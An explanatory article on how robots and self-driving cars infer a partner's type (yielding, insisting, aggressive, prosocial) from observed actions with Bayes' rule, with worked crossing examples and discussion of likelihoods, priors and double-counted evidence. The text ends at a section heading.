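# Inferring a partner's type from its actions, and the safety cost of a wrong inference

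## Partner types and why they matter for coordination

Partner-type inference is a method for helping a robot or software agent work with a stranger. The agent watches what the stranger does, keeps updating its estimate of what type of partner the stranger is, and chooses its own actions to suit. Engineers use the method for cars that meet human drivers at junctions, robot arms that share a bench with a person, and programs that join a team in a cooperative game. The research field of ad hoc teamwork studies cooperation between partners who have not met before or agreed on a plan. The tools come from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and from Bayesian statistics, which represents beliefs as probabilities and updates them with new evidence.

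The *agent* is the robot or program whose decisions someone is designing. The *partner* is the other person, robot or program, whose behaviour the agent does not control. A partner need not be cooperative, and may only want the agent to stay out of its way.

### Two orders of passing

A robot and a partner reach a narrow crossing at the same moment, and only one of them can use it at a time. The robot can go or wait. Waiting delays it by 4 seconds. Going causes no delay if the partner yields, but if the partner goes too, they clash. A clash counts as C seconds of delay, where C is the delay a designer would accept to avoid one clash and is much larger than 4. This puts delay and danger on one scale, as *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) does for a small self-driving vehicle.

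Suppose the partner faces the same costs. Each cell below gives the seconds lost by the robot, then by the partner.

| | Partner waits | Partner goes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot waits | 4, 4 | 4, 0 |
| Robot goes | 0, 4 | C, C |

Game theorists call this Chicken, after two drivers who head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions, one per party, in which neither party can gain by changing only its own action. If the robot goes and the partner waits, the robot loses nothing and would do worse by waiting. The partner loses 4 seconds but would lose C by going. That order of passing is therefore an equilibrium, and the reverse order is too, for the same reason. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, because either party could save 4 seconds by going.

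There is also an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. Each goes with probability 4/C, so the other has the same expected loss whether it goes or waits. This treats the two sides equally, but the outcome is poor because each loses 4 seconds on average, the same as if it always waited, and they occasionally crash.

The robot can choose between two sensible orders of passing, and each suits a different party. If each side expects the other to give way, both go and they clash. *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (Bansal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes the same structure for two robot arms that move blocks in a shared space. Each equilibrium lets a different arm reach its goal first, and a collision is likely if each arm picks the one that favours it. Parties can also collide when they have no conflict of interest. Two parties who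 meet head-on can pass on the left or on the right, and *MultiNash-PF* (2024) points out that both are acceptable equilibria, but a mismatch between them can still end in a collision.

*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that can compute several equilibria for one simulated traffic scene. When robots followed trajectories from different equilibria, they collided in most of the cases tested. Almost all scenarios still produced a collision when the robots replanned, with each one observing the others' positions at every step and solving the game again in its own favour. The rare exceptions had simple geometry, such as cars that start far apart on a racetrack. The researchers suggest that mismatched equilibria could explain accidents in which a driver misjudges another's path or speed, a factor in at least 13%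 of US accidents according to a 2013 report they cite. This conjecture probably attributes too many accidents to mismatched equilibria, since a driver can misjudge a speed without any disagreement about who goes first.

The replanning result matters most here. Those robots had up-to-date positions for everyone in the scene but no estimate of what the others would choose to do, and they still crashed.

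### What counts as a type

A *type* is a hidden, fairly stable property of the partner that determines how it tends to act, such as a preference, a personality or a driving style. The *type set* is the list or range of types that the agent considers possible. At the crossing, these are yielding and insisting. The agent's *belief* is the probability it gives to each type. The *likelihood* is the probability that a partner of a given type would take the observed action, such as the probability that an insisting partner would speed up on the approach. After each action, the agent uses Bayes' rule to compute a new belief from the old belief and the likelihoods.

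An agent's *best response* is the action that serves it best, given what it expects its partner to do. The robot's best response to a yielding partner is to go, which costs 0 instead of 4. Its best response to an insisting partner is to wait, which costs 4 instead of C. A robot that knows its partner's type can therefore tell whether it should pass first or second.

A partner's goal, capability and momentary plan are also hidden, and they can produce the same behaviour as its type. Its goal is the place or result it wants, and two drivers who both want to turn left can treat oncoming traffic completely differently. Its capability is what it is able to do. A loaded lorry that cannot stop in time rolls into the crossing just as an insisting driver would. Its momentary plan is what it is about to do, and a driver who normally insists may hang back once to read a street sign. The type is worth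 inferring because it carries over to the next crossing, while the plan ends with the manoeuvre.

Researchers draw broadly similar distinctions. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) reviews 200 models of driver behaviour and separates intention estimation (what a driver will do in the immediate future, such as change lane) from trait estimation (skills, preferences and style). In the experiments of *RecBayes* (2025), the team's strategy, the task or both can vary, and an agent has to identify whichever varies. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys type-based reasoning and plan recognition as different families of method.

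The boundary between type and capability is unclear. Brown and colleagues count skill as a trait, alongside fatigue and distraction. If the robot at the crossing classifies the loaded lorry as "insisting" when the lorry can't stop in time, it will still correctly wait. The mistake matters later, when the same lorry has plenty of room to stop and the robot still expects it not to yield.

### Harsanyi's types and tasks with many steps

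The notion of a type goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Earlier game theory dealt almost entirely with games in which every player knows the rules and everyone's payoffs. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) explained why it had made so little progress with other games. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The first firm's choice depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs. It also depends on what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, on what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's beliefs, and so on without end.

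Harsanyi avoided the regress by adding a fictional lottery to the game. Before play starts, the lottery assigns each player a type from a population of possible types. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the odds. The players then know the rules and lack only the results of some earlier chance moves, as in a card game, and game theory already had methods for that.

A player's type, in Harsanyi's sense, covers more than a driving style. It includes the player's payoffs, its resources and its beliefs about the other players. It can also represent a missing capability, because an action that a player cannot take is equivalent, for the analysis, to one with a payoff so low that the player never chooses it. This treatment hides the difference between a player that will not stop and one that cannot, which may matter to an engineer.

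Two things stood between this idea and a working robot. Harsanyi's games have no notion of a situation that changes as the players act, and they assume that everyone knows the odds of the lottery, which an agent facing a stranger does not. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, dealt with the missing time steps by joining Harsanyi's types to stochastic games, an older model in which joint actions move the players from one state to another. The result is the *stochastic Bayesian game*. It consists of

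- a set of states, with a starting state and end states at which the task is over;
- for each player, a set of actions, a set of types, and a payoff that depends on the state, everyone's actions and the player's own type;
- for each player, a strategy π(H, a, θ), the probability that a player of type θ takes action a after the history H of states and actions so far;
- the probabilities with which joint actions lead from one state to the next, and a probability distribution from which the types come.

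At each step, chance assigns each player a type, which in the simplest case stays the same throughout. Each player learns its own type, all players act and receive their payoffs, and the game moves to its next state. A type in this model is in effect a complete program that maps the history to action probabilities. These probabilities, written π, also give the likelihood of each observed action.

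Albrecht and Ramamoorthy replace the unknown odds with a guess. The designer writes down a set of possible types, and the agent keeps a belief over them. At each step, the agent looks ahead through possible futures and takes the action with the best expected long-run payoff. This procedure, called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, computes a best response and does not try to steer everyone to an equilibrium. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy defend that choice on several grounds in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015). Equilibrium theory assumes perfectly rational players, and there is evidence that people are not perfectly rational. An equilibrium also prescribes behaviour for every player, while the designer controls only one agent. And where several equilibria exist with different payoffs, reaching one of them may not be the best the agent could have done. The procedure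 still depends on the designer's guess, and nothing in it guarantees that the set includes the partner's real type.

### Getting by without inference

A designer can skip inferring the partner's type and fix a rule in advance. The cautious rule minimizes the worst-case loss. Going can lose C and waiting can lose at most 4, so the robot always waits. It never causes a clash, but it loses 4 seconds even when the partner would have let it through. In traffic the delay tends to grow. Soni and Fox describe the "freezing robot problem", in which pedestrians quickly learn that they can step in front of a vehicle that always yields, and the vehicle makes no progress. The robot cannot opt out of the contest either, because refusing to play Chicken is effectively the same as swerving (*Elements of Game Theory*, 2015).

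Under the assertive rule, the robot always goes, aiming for the equilibrium that suits it. This is the fastest rule when the partner yields, but it produces a clash every time the partner insists. That makes it unacceptable where C is a serious injury and there is more than a remote possibility of meeting an insisting partner.

Soni and Fox tested a controller on a real vehicle that treats an encounter with a pedestrian as a series of small games of Chicken. Twice a second, it chooses at random between full and half speed, and it becomes more likely to choose half speed as the vehicle and pedestrian get closer. The small chance that the vehicle will not yield is meant to be a credible threat. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested situations and the vehicle won 43%. The controller keeps no record of a pedestrian's past actions, so it uses the same odds for timid and pushy pedestrians.

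A shared norm works better than any of these when everyone follows it. At a four-way stop, first come, first served lets drivers coordinate without knowing anything about each other. Bansal and colleagues gave their robot a norm that favours the arm with the shortest clear path to its goal. Engle and colleagues propose that all robots optimise one common objective, which an outside arbitrator could set, so that they reach the same equilibrium. But a norm doesn't help when a partner ignores it, as a selfish partner does just when the norm is needed.

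The remaining option is to ask the partner its type. This can be the easiest solution when the two sides share a language, and *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests how well language-model agents coordinate in free conversation with no protocol agreed beforehand. Two cars approaching a junction rarely have the time or a channel to talk. Even when they do, the partner may not answer truthfully. At the crossing, a yielding partner also saves 4 seconds if the robot believes it is insisting and lets it through first. Every partner therefore has a reason to say "I'm not stopping", and the robot can rely on the answer only as far as it can trust the partner to be honest.

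### What experiments count

Studies of these methods report some mix of safety and speed measures. A *collision* is actual contact. A *safety stop* is a halt that the system triggers to prevent an impending collision. *Hard braking*, a common measure in driving studies, is deceleration beyond a threshold that the researchers set, so the count depends on their choice. *Task time* can refer to the agent, the partner or the pair, and the choice matters because a robot that always waits makes its partner look efficient. Work on ad hoc teamwork often uses broader scores. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy define flexibility as the average probability that the agent finishes its task across different partners, and efficiency as its average payoff per time step in the tasks it does finish.

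Many studies count near misses instead of collisions because researchers can't let a vehicle hit a volunteer. Collisions can also be too rare to show how well a controller works. Soni and Fox recorded 27 pedestrians making 20 crossings each. The vehicle hit no one in those 540 crossings, although the safety passenger made three emergency stops.

Stops in a laboratory are an unreliable guide to crashes outside it, because people who feel safe take chances that they would not take with a car on a road. All three of the pedestrians involved in those stops said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive without one on board. Stronger evidence comes from the weight that pedestrians seemed to give to a clash. When Soni and Fox fitted their model to the walking data, the best value for C was 3 seconds, where they would have expected something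 like millions for a real collision. The vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second, the volunteers knew that someone would stop it, and the model counted an uncomfortably close pass as a clash.

Bansal and colleagues report "collisions" in the abstract of their pick-and-place study, but they measured safety stops. They also attached no time penalty to a stop, to keep the two measures independent. That is reasonable for an experiment, but it makes a pushy robot look better than it would in a real workshop, where it would lose time at every stop.

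## Updating a belief about a partner from one action to the next

The robot at the crossing cannot see whether its partner is yielding or insisting, but it can watch how the partner approaches. Bayes' rule determines how much each action should change the robot's belief. For a finite type set, the rule is

P(θ | s, a) = P(a | s, θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(a | s, θ′) × P(θ′)

Here a is the observed action, s is the situation in which the partner took it, P(θ) is the prior for type θ, and P(a | s, θ) is the likelihood. The sum over every type θ′ in the set equals the probability that the agent gave to the action before seeing it. Dividing by this sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

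### One cycle at the crossing

Suppose the robot checks the partner's speed several times during the approach. Between one check and the next, a yielding partner slows down with probability 0.7 and an insisting partner with probability 0.1. The robot knows nothing else about the partner, so it starts with one half for each type. Each update has four steps:

1. The robot observes an action. Here, the partner slows down.
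2. It computes the likelihood of that action under each type, 0.7 for yielding and 0.1 for insisting.
3. It multiplies each prior by its likelihood: 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.
4. It normalises by dividing both results by their sum, 0.40, which gives 0.875 and 0.125.

The posterior then serves as the prior for the next check.

| Slowdowns seen | Yielding | Insisting | Odds of yielding |
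|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 49 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 343 to 1 |

The arithmetic is easier in odds. The new odds are the old odds times the *likelihood ratio*, which is the likelihood under one type divided by the likelihood under the other:

P(yielding | s, a) / P(insisting | s, a) = [P(yielding) / P(insisting)] × [P(a | s, yielding) / P(a | s, insisting)]

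Each slowdown multiplies the odds that the partner is the yielding type by 0.7/0.1 = 7. If the partner holds its speed instead, the likelihoods are 0.3 for a yielding partner and 0.9 for an insisting one, so the odds fall by a factor of 3. A slowdown is stronger evidence because insisting partners rarely slow down, while yielding partners often hold their speed for a while.

Because multiplication gives the same result in any order, two slowdowns and one held speed leave the odds at about 16 to 1 whichever came first. A human driver would probably distinguish a car that slowed twice and then held its speed from one that held its speed and then slowed twice. The robot can do so only if its likelihoods depend on what the partner did earlier.

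Albrecht and colleagues call this the *product posterior*, because the likelihood of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of its actions. It is the standard form in work on types. Multiplying many small probabilities causes numerical errors on a computer, so programs often add their logarithms instead. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for a robot that drives among pedestrians. When there are too many types to list, engineers often use particle filters, which represent the belief by a large sample of possible types.

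### Where the likelihoods come from

The accuracy of the update depends on the likelihoods, here 0.7 and 0.1. Albrecht and colleagues list three ways to get types, which in turn supply the likelihoods. An expert can write the types by hand, a program can generate them from the task description, or machine learning can extract them from records of past behaviour.

Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, used drone recordings of about 45,000 kilometres of highway driving to estimate whether a driver will keep the lane, move left or move right within the next few seconds. Such an intention is a momentary plan rather than a type, but the arithmetic is the same. For each intention, they fitted a mixture of bell curves to the speeds and accelerations of drivers who went on to carry it out. The height of the fitted curve at a new observation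 is the likelihood of that observation under that intention. The method was less accurate when they added twelve measurements of neighbouring cars to the four measurements of the car itself.

The second method starts from a classifier, a program trained to output the probability of each intention given an observation. This probability is a posterior, so it already includes a prior, which is the share of each intention in the training data. Dividing the posterior by that share gives a number proportional to the likelihood. Without this step, the agent would count the prior twice. If 90% of the drivers in the training data yielded, the classifier's output would be biased towards yielding, and the agent would multiply that bias into its belief at every update.

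Fitted likelihoods hold for conditions like those in the data. These recordings show human drivers interacting with each other on highways in sunny daytime weather. People may treat a robot differently, as pedestrians did in Soni and Fox's trials when they deliberately tested the safety passenger.

### The noisily rational model

A designer with no records can derive likelihoods from what each type wants. A perfectly rational partner would always take its best action, and a single lapse would then rule out its true type. The *noisily rational model*, also called the Boltzmann or softmax model, allows for lapses:

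P(a | s, θ) = exp(β × Q(s, a, θ)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′, θ))

Q(s, a, θ) is the value of action a to a partner of type θ, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the partner. The partner is more likely to choose actions with higher value, and β sets how strongly value affects the choice. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) calls β a rationality index. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and when β is large the partner almost always picks the best one.

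With two actions, only the difference between their values matters. The probability of the first action is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)), where d is its value minus the value of the second. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this formula to people comparing two outputs of a language model, and varies β so that less reliable comparisons have less influence.

At the crossing, value can be measured in seconds. Suppose that slowing down is worth 0.85 seconds more to a yielding partner than holding speed, and 2.2 seconds less to an insisting one. With β = 1, the model gives the likelihoods used above. With other values of β, the same slowdown can be much stronger or weaker evidence that the partner is yielding.

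| β | P(slows, if yielding) | P(slows, if insisting) | Belief in "insisting" after one slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.001 | 0.0015 |

When β is low, the robot expects partners to act nearly at random and learns almost nothing from the slowdown, whereas a high β makes it nearly certain of the partner's type after one slowdown. A high β also means that a lapse misleads the robot more. If a yielding partner holds its speed once because the driver is reading a street sign, the robot's belief in "insisting" rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when β is 1 and to 0.93 when β is 3.

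The designer also has to define value. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), where a robot helps a user steer towards an object, the value of a movement is the distance it covers towards the goal minus a penalty for effort. Liu and colleagues use a reward for reaching a task, and this reward shrinks with distance. Because β multiplies the value, it depends on the units in which value is measured. A β of 1 per second is the same as a β of 60 per minute, so fitted βs from different studies are comparable only if the studies measure value in the same way.

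In this model, lapses become exponentially rarer as the penalty for them grows, which fits accidents poorly. Suppose the robot is already going, and the partner's penalty is C = 100 seconds for a clash and 4 for waiting. With β = 1, the probability that the partner drives into the robot is about exp(−96), or 2 in 10⁴². Real drivers do hit things, usually because they did not look, and failures to look do not become rarer at that rate as the stakes rise. A robot that relies on this model alone will badly underestimate the risk from an inattentive partner.

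*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) separates kinds of error that the single β lumps together. People can pursue a mistaken goal, plan only a limited way ahead, or fail to carry out a good plan, for instance by dropping a block. Separating these errors makes the model more complex and its exact posterior intractable, so the paper approximates the posterior.

A designer who is unsure of β can include it in the belief. Lu and colleagues use a belief over every combination of a pedestrian's possible goals and a few values of β, such as 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5. If the pedestrian wanders, a low β becomes more probable, and the robot's predictions spread out instead of settling on the wrong goal. Some researchers therefore treat β as a measure of how much to trust the model.

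### Inverse planning

This way of deriving likelihoods owes much to cognitive science. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people interpret each other through *inverse planning*. A planner works out which actions would reach a given goal efficiently, and inverse planning reverses this by using Bayes' rule to infer which goals would have made the observed actions sensible. Because the likelihoods come from a planner, an observer can judge behaviour in a place where it has never watched anyone before.

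The researchers showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C, and asked them to rate how likely each goal was at various points along the path. In some mazes a wall blocked the direct route to B, and in others the wall had a gap. When the dot walked around a solid wall, people rated A and B about equally. When it walked around a wall with a gap, they rated B much lower, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The dot moved the same way in both cases, and only its alternatives differed. Inverse planning reproduces this result because its likelihoods depend on how the chosen action compares with the ones the partner passed up.

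The best version of the model, in which the dot could occasionally change its goal, correlated with people's ratings at 0.97. A simple rule that used only the dot's latest move reached 0.96. The full calculation therefore added little in most of these mazes. It helped mainly on paths where the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier route was not. The researchers drew the paths themselves, so the experiment is evidence about how people judge behaviour, not how they behave.

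The version with one fixed goal fitted best at β = 0.5, and the version with changing goals fitted best at β = 2. The fixed-goal version could explain a detour only as noise. A low fitted β may therefore mean either that partners are erratic or that the type set is missing the reason for their actions.

Liu and colleagues applied Baker and colleagues' model to a collaborative task in which a person and a simulated robot share a list of jobs at different places on a screen. As the person's figure moves, the robot updates the probability that the person is heading to each job, and replans around the most likely one. In a pilot, they fitted the same kind of model to people's choices of which job to do next, and the best-fitting β was 1.05.

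### Several ways to do the same thing

Partners with the same aim can pursue it in different ways. At the crossing, one yielding driver brakes early, while another barely slows and steers to pass behind the robot. If the robot only recognizes braking as yielding, it will mistake the second driver for an insisting one.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, give each goal a "policy bank", a collection of reasonable ways to reach it. The likelihood of an action is its average probability over the n policies in the bank:

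P(a | s, θ) = (1/n) × Σ πᵢ(a | s, θ)

If partners who brake early slow down with probability 0.95, those who steer behind slow down with probability 0.45, and the two kinds are equally likely, then a yielding partner slows down with probability (0.95 + 0.45)/2 = 0.7.

Equal weights are a simplification. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), in which a robot learns from a few demonstrations, uses a hierarchy of two noisily rational models, each with its own β. The first β sets how strongly the demonstrator favors efficient plans over inefficient ones, and the second sets how closely the demonstrator's movements follow the chosen plan.

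The weights should also change as evidence comes in, because a driver who has started to steer around the robot will probably continue. Suppose the partner holds its speed at two checks in a row. If the robot resets the weights to equal at each check, the likelihood under "yielding" is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the belief in "insisting" rises from 0.5 to 0.90. If the robot instead assumes that each driver sticks to one way of yielding, the likelihood is (0.05² + 0.55²)/2 = 0.15, and the belief rises only to 0.84. Resetting the weights therefore makes the robot too quick to conclude that a partner who is yielding by steering around it is insisting.

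### Actions that fit every type

An action that every type would take with the same probability has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the belief. For example, yielding and insisting drivers both hold their speed a hundred metres from the crossing, so the robot learns nothing about a driver's type by watching it there.

Shared tasks can involve many such actions. In Ghose and colleagues' kitchen task, a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knows which. Fetching water or a spoon fits many of the recipes. But once the ingredients common to salad and stew are on the table, the person has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which distinguishes the two meals. The researchers call such a state a *critical decision point*. They find these states by measuring how much the probabilities of the next action differ between each pair of goals,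 then adding up the differences. A total of zero means that the next action will give no information about the goal.

The robot's model has to account for actions that are uninformative. If there is a speed bump before the crossing, drivers who insist on going first will slow down too, so the correct likelihood ratio is close to 1. A robot whose model leaves out the bump will still multiply the odds of yielding by 7, and will grow confident that the driver is giving way when the driver was slowing for the bump.

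### Counting the same evidence many times

Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if each observation is independent of the earlier ones once the type is known. Successive camera frames are far from independent. At 25 frames a second, one second of braking fills 25 frames, and a driver whose foot is on the brake in one frame will almost certainly have it there in the next. If the robot treats every frame as a new slowdown with a ratio of 7, it multiplies the odds of yielding by 7²⁵, or about 10²¹, when the driver's single decision justifies multiplying them only by 7.

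At those odds, the robot would go no matter how bad a clash would be. If the driver then stopped braking, the robot would need to see the driver hold a steady speed for 45 frames, nearly two seconds, before the odds were even again.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) illustrates this kind of double-counting with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Roboticists have long known about the problem. Thrun (2002) argues that every probabilistic model of a robot, however detailed, makes false independence assumptions because it leaves out some variable that affects many readings at once. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2024) describe the same problem in range sensors, where treating the beams as independent makes the robot overconfident.

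Kılınç and colleagues acknowledge that their frames, at 25 a second, are only approximately independent, and assume that the error is negligible. That seems optimistic for raw probabilities, but two features of their method reduce the error's effect. First, in most of their experiments, the calculation restarts from equal probabilities and uses only the last 0.4 seconds, or about ten frames, though with the crossing's numbers, ten frames would still give odds of 280 million to 1. Second, they calibrate the results, adjusting them on separate data until events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. One of their calibration methods has a mathematical guarantee that requires independent samples, so, as they point out, the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to successive frames.

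Another remedy is to estimate how many independent observations the correlated ones are equivalent to. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household. If each pair of n observations has correlation τ, a common rule treats them as n / (1 + (n − 1)τ) independent ones. For 25 frames with a correlation of 0.9, that is 1.1 observations, and the belief in "insisting" after one second of braking is about 0.10, close to the 0.125 for a single slowdown. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), which deals with evidence in case studies, compares this rescaling with an exact calculation and recommends the exact one, though both require the correlation as an input.

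Some systems damp each update instead. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) infers which of six objects the operator of a robot arm wants to pick up. The new belief is 0.2 times the old belief plus 0.8 times the product of the old belief and the likelihood. At the crossing, after rescaling, one slowdown would lower the belief in "insisting" to 0.27 instead of 0.125. This much damping reduces the effect of a noisy frame but doesn't prevent overcounting. After 25 frames, the belief in "insisting" would still be about 1 in 70 billion.

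Evidence from two sensors can also overlap. Genua and colleagues multiply the likelihood of the operator's gaze by the likelihood of the joystick movement, which treats the two as independent given the goal. People tend to look where they are steering, so if an operator glances at the wrong object and drifts towards it, the system counts one slip as two pieces of evidence. Their robot takes more control as its belief becomes more certain, so overconfidence would make it take over too early.

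### How a strong prior delays correction

The prior is often chosen for convenience. Lu and colleagues start with equal probabilities, as do Ghose and colleagues. Equal probabilities can still favor some kinds of type over others, depending on how the designer divides up the type set. The 30 meals in the kitchen include seven salads and three pasta dishes, so giving each meal the same probability makes a salad more than twice as likely as pasta before the person has touched anything.

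A designer with good statistics can choose more accurate starting odds, but the robot then takes longer to recognize a rare type of driver. Suppose 99% of the drivers at the crossing yield, so the robot starts with odds of 99 to 1 for "yielding", and it meets an insisting driver who holds speed at every check. Each check divides the odds by 3, so "yielding" is still slightly more likely after four checks and becomes less likely only after the fifth. From even odds, one check would have been enough. The opposite mistake is quicker to correct. A robot that starts at 99 to 1 for "insisting" switches to "yielding" after three slowdowns, because each one divides the odds by 7. With these likelihoods, the robot takes longer to correct the error that can cause a clash than the error that only wastes time.

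A strong prior is still right on average if the statistics are accurate, since it keeps the robot from treating the 99 drivers who yield as if they might not. The delay in updating harms the robot when it meets the rare driver who doesn't yield, or when the statistics were collected somewhere other than where it drives. A prior of exactly zero is worse, because no evidence can raise it.

Evidence from earlier in an encounter has the same effect as a strong prior. In some of Baker and colleagues' animations, the dot first went around the wall, as if heading for A, and then turned towards B. Participants switched to B straight away. The version of the model that assumes one fixed goal still gave A the higher probability, because everything the dot had done before the turn counted against B.

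The starting belief, or prior, can also matter long after the first few actions. Albrecht and colleagues compared priors in a large set of simulated games and found that the choice of prior could significantly change the agent's long-term payoffs. The size of the effect depended on how far ahead the agent planned. An agent acts on its early beliefs, and those actions affect what its partner does next and so what the agent observes.

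## Continuous traits, capabilities and learned recognisers

The robot at the crossing has only two types in its type set, and many real drivers would fall between them. A designer can instead treat the type as a number on a scale, such as how aggressively someone drives, or as a list of things the partner can and cannot do. Machine learning can also produce a description of the partner that nobody wrote by hand. Bayes' rule applies to all of these in principle, but in practice there are too many types to list, or nobody can write down the likelihoods, so each method replaces part of the calculation with something easier to compute.

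### Aggressiveness on a scale

In a *particle filter*, each sampled type is a particle, and the more particles there are near a value, the more probable that value is. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, use such a filter to estimate the aggressiveness of each driver around a self-driving car on a simulated freeway. Aggressiveness sets eight parameters of two standard traffic models, one for speeding up and braking and one for changing lanes. Four of the eight are:

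| Parameter | Timid (0) | Normal (0.5) | Aggressive (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed (m/s) | 27.8 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Desired gap to the car ahead (s) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Politeness to other cars when changing lanes | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

For each car, the filter keeps 500 particles, and each particle is one value of aggressiveness. Every 0.75 seconds it does the following:

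1. It draws 500 new particles from the old ones, choosing each in proportion to its weight. It copies particles with high weights several times and drops many of those with low weights.
2. It shifts 10% of the new particles by a small random amount. Otherwise, repeated copying would eventually leave only a few distinct values, and the filter could not move to a better one.
3. For each particle, it simulates the car for one time step as if the driver had that aggressiveness, with some random variation in speed.
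4. It gives the particle a new weight of exp(−e²/2σ²), where e is the difference between the simulated and the real speed and σ is 0.5 m/s. If the simulated car made a lane change that the real one didn't, or missed one that it did, the filter multiplies the weight by 0.2.

The weight takes the place of the likelihood. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s on an open road, and 0.75 seconds later it is travelling at 30.9 m/s. With the usual settings of the traffic model and no random variation, three of the particles would fare like this:

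| Aggressiveness | Predicted speed (m/s) | Weight | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.8 | 0.09 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 30.4 | 0.61 | 36% |
| 1 | 31.0 | 0.98 | 58% |

If the aggressive particle had also predicted a lane change that didn't happen, its weight would fall to 0.20, and the normal driver would be the most probable type, at 68%. The researchers tuned the factor of 0.2 by hand. It makes a wrong lane prediction reduce a particle's weight as much as a speed error of 0.9 m/s does.

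This calculation includes random variation in speed twice, in the simulation and again in the weight, so each observation changes the belief less than it would under Bayes' rule. This slows updating, but is less serious than counting every camera frame as new evidence.

A more serious problem is that most driving reveals little about most traits. The simulated cars spent most of their time near their desired speed, so the filter could estimate that easily. But how hard a driver brakes, or whether they make room for a merging car, shows only when something forces them to react. Using a single number for aggressiveness avoids this problem by assuming that fast drivers are always impolite, so speed reveals politeness. Sunberg and colleagues also simulated drivers whose traits varied independently, and gave the filter 1,000 particles that each held a value for every parameter. The filter could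 still estimate desired speed, but it learned little about how a driver would react to the self-driving car, so inference helped less.

Whether these traits go together in real drivers needs to be measured. A robot that assumes they do will mistake a courteous fast driver for an impolite one and lose some time. It will also mistake a slow, stubborn driver for a polite one and predict that the driver will let it in.

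### How much a driver cares about others

Aggressiveness describes how someone drives. *Social value orientation*, a term from social psychology, describes a reason for it, namely the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes compared with their own. Researchers usually write it as an angle φ:

value to the driver = cos φ × own outcome + sin φ × other's outcome

At 0° the driver cares only about their own outcome, at 45° they weigh their own and the other person's outcomes equally, and at 90° they care only about the other person's. A driver with a negative angle would accept a loss to make the other person worse off.

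Psychologists measure the angle in the laboratory, often by asking people to divide money. In 2019, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues estimated it from the way people drive. TU Delft's *Predicting people's driving personality* reports that Pierson expected estimation from observed motion to matter far beyond driving.

A single choice limits what the partner's angle can be. Suppose the partner reaches the crossing just before the robot, and the robot will adapt to the partner's choice. If waiting delays the partner by 4 seconds and saves the robot 4 seconds, the partner waits only if sin φ is greater than cos φ, so the angle must be above 45°. If the same delay would save the robot 12 seconds, any partner with an angle above about 18° would wait. A partner who waits in the second case but not in the first must therefore have an angle between about 18° and 45°. The noisily rational model replaces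 these hard limits with likelihoods.

On a real road, neither driver simply fits in with the other, and the best action for each depends on what the other does. The estimate then has to come from an *inverse game*. Ordinary game theory starts from what the drivers value and works out an equilibrium. An inverse game starts from the recorded driving and searches for the values that would make it an equilibrium:

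1. Choose a set of weights for each driver.
2. Solve the game to find the equilibrium paths.
3. Measure how far these paths are from the recorded ones.
4. Adjust the weights and repeat until the difference is as small as possible.

This is inverse planning with a game in place of the planner. *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), the patent application for Schwarting and colleagues' method, describes a version in which the car estimates other drivers' social value orientation and predicts their behaviour by solving for a Nash equilibrium. The team told Autonomous Vehicle International that including social value orientation reduced prediction error by 25% on 92 merges by human drivers.

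### Yielding out of kindness or out of caution

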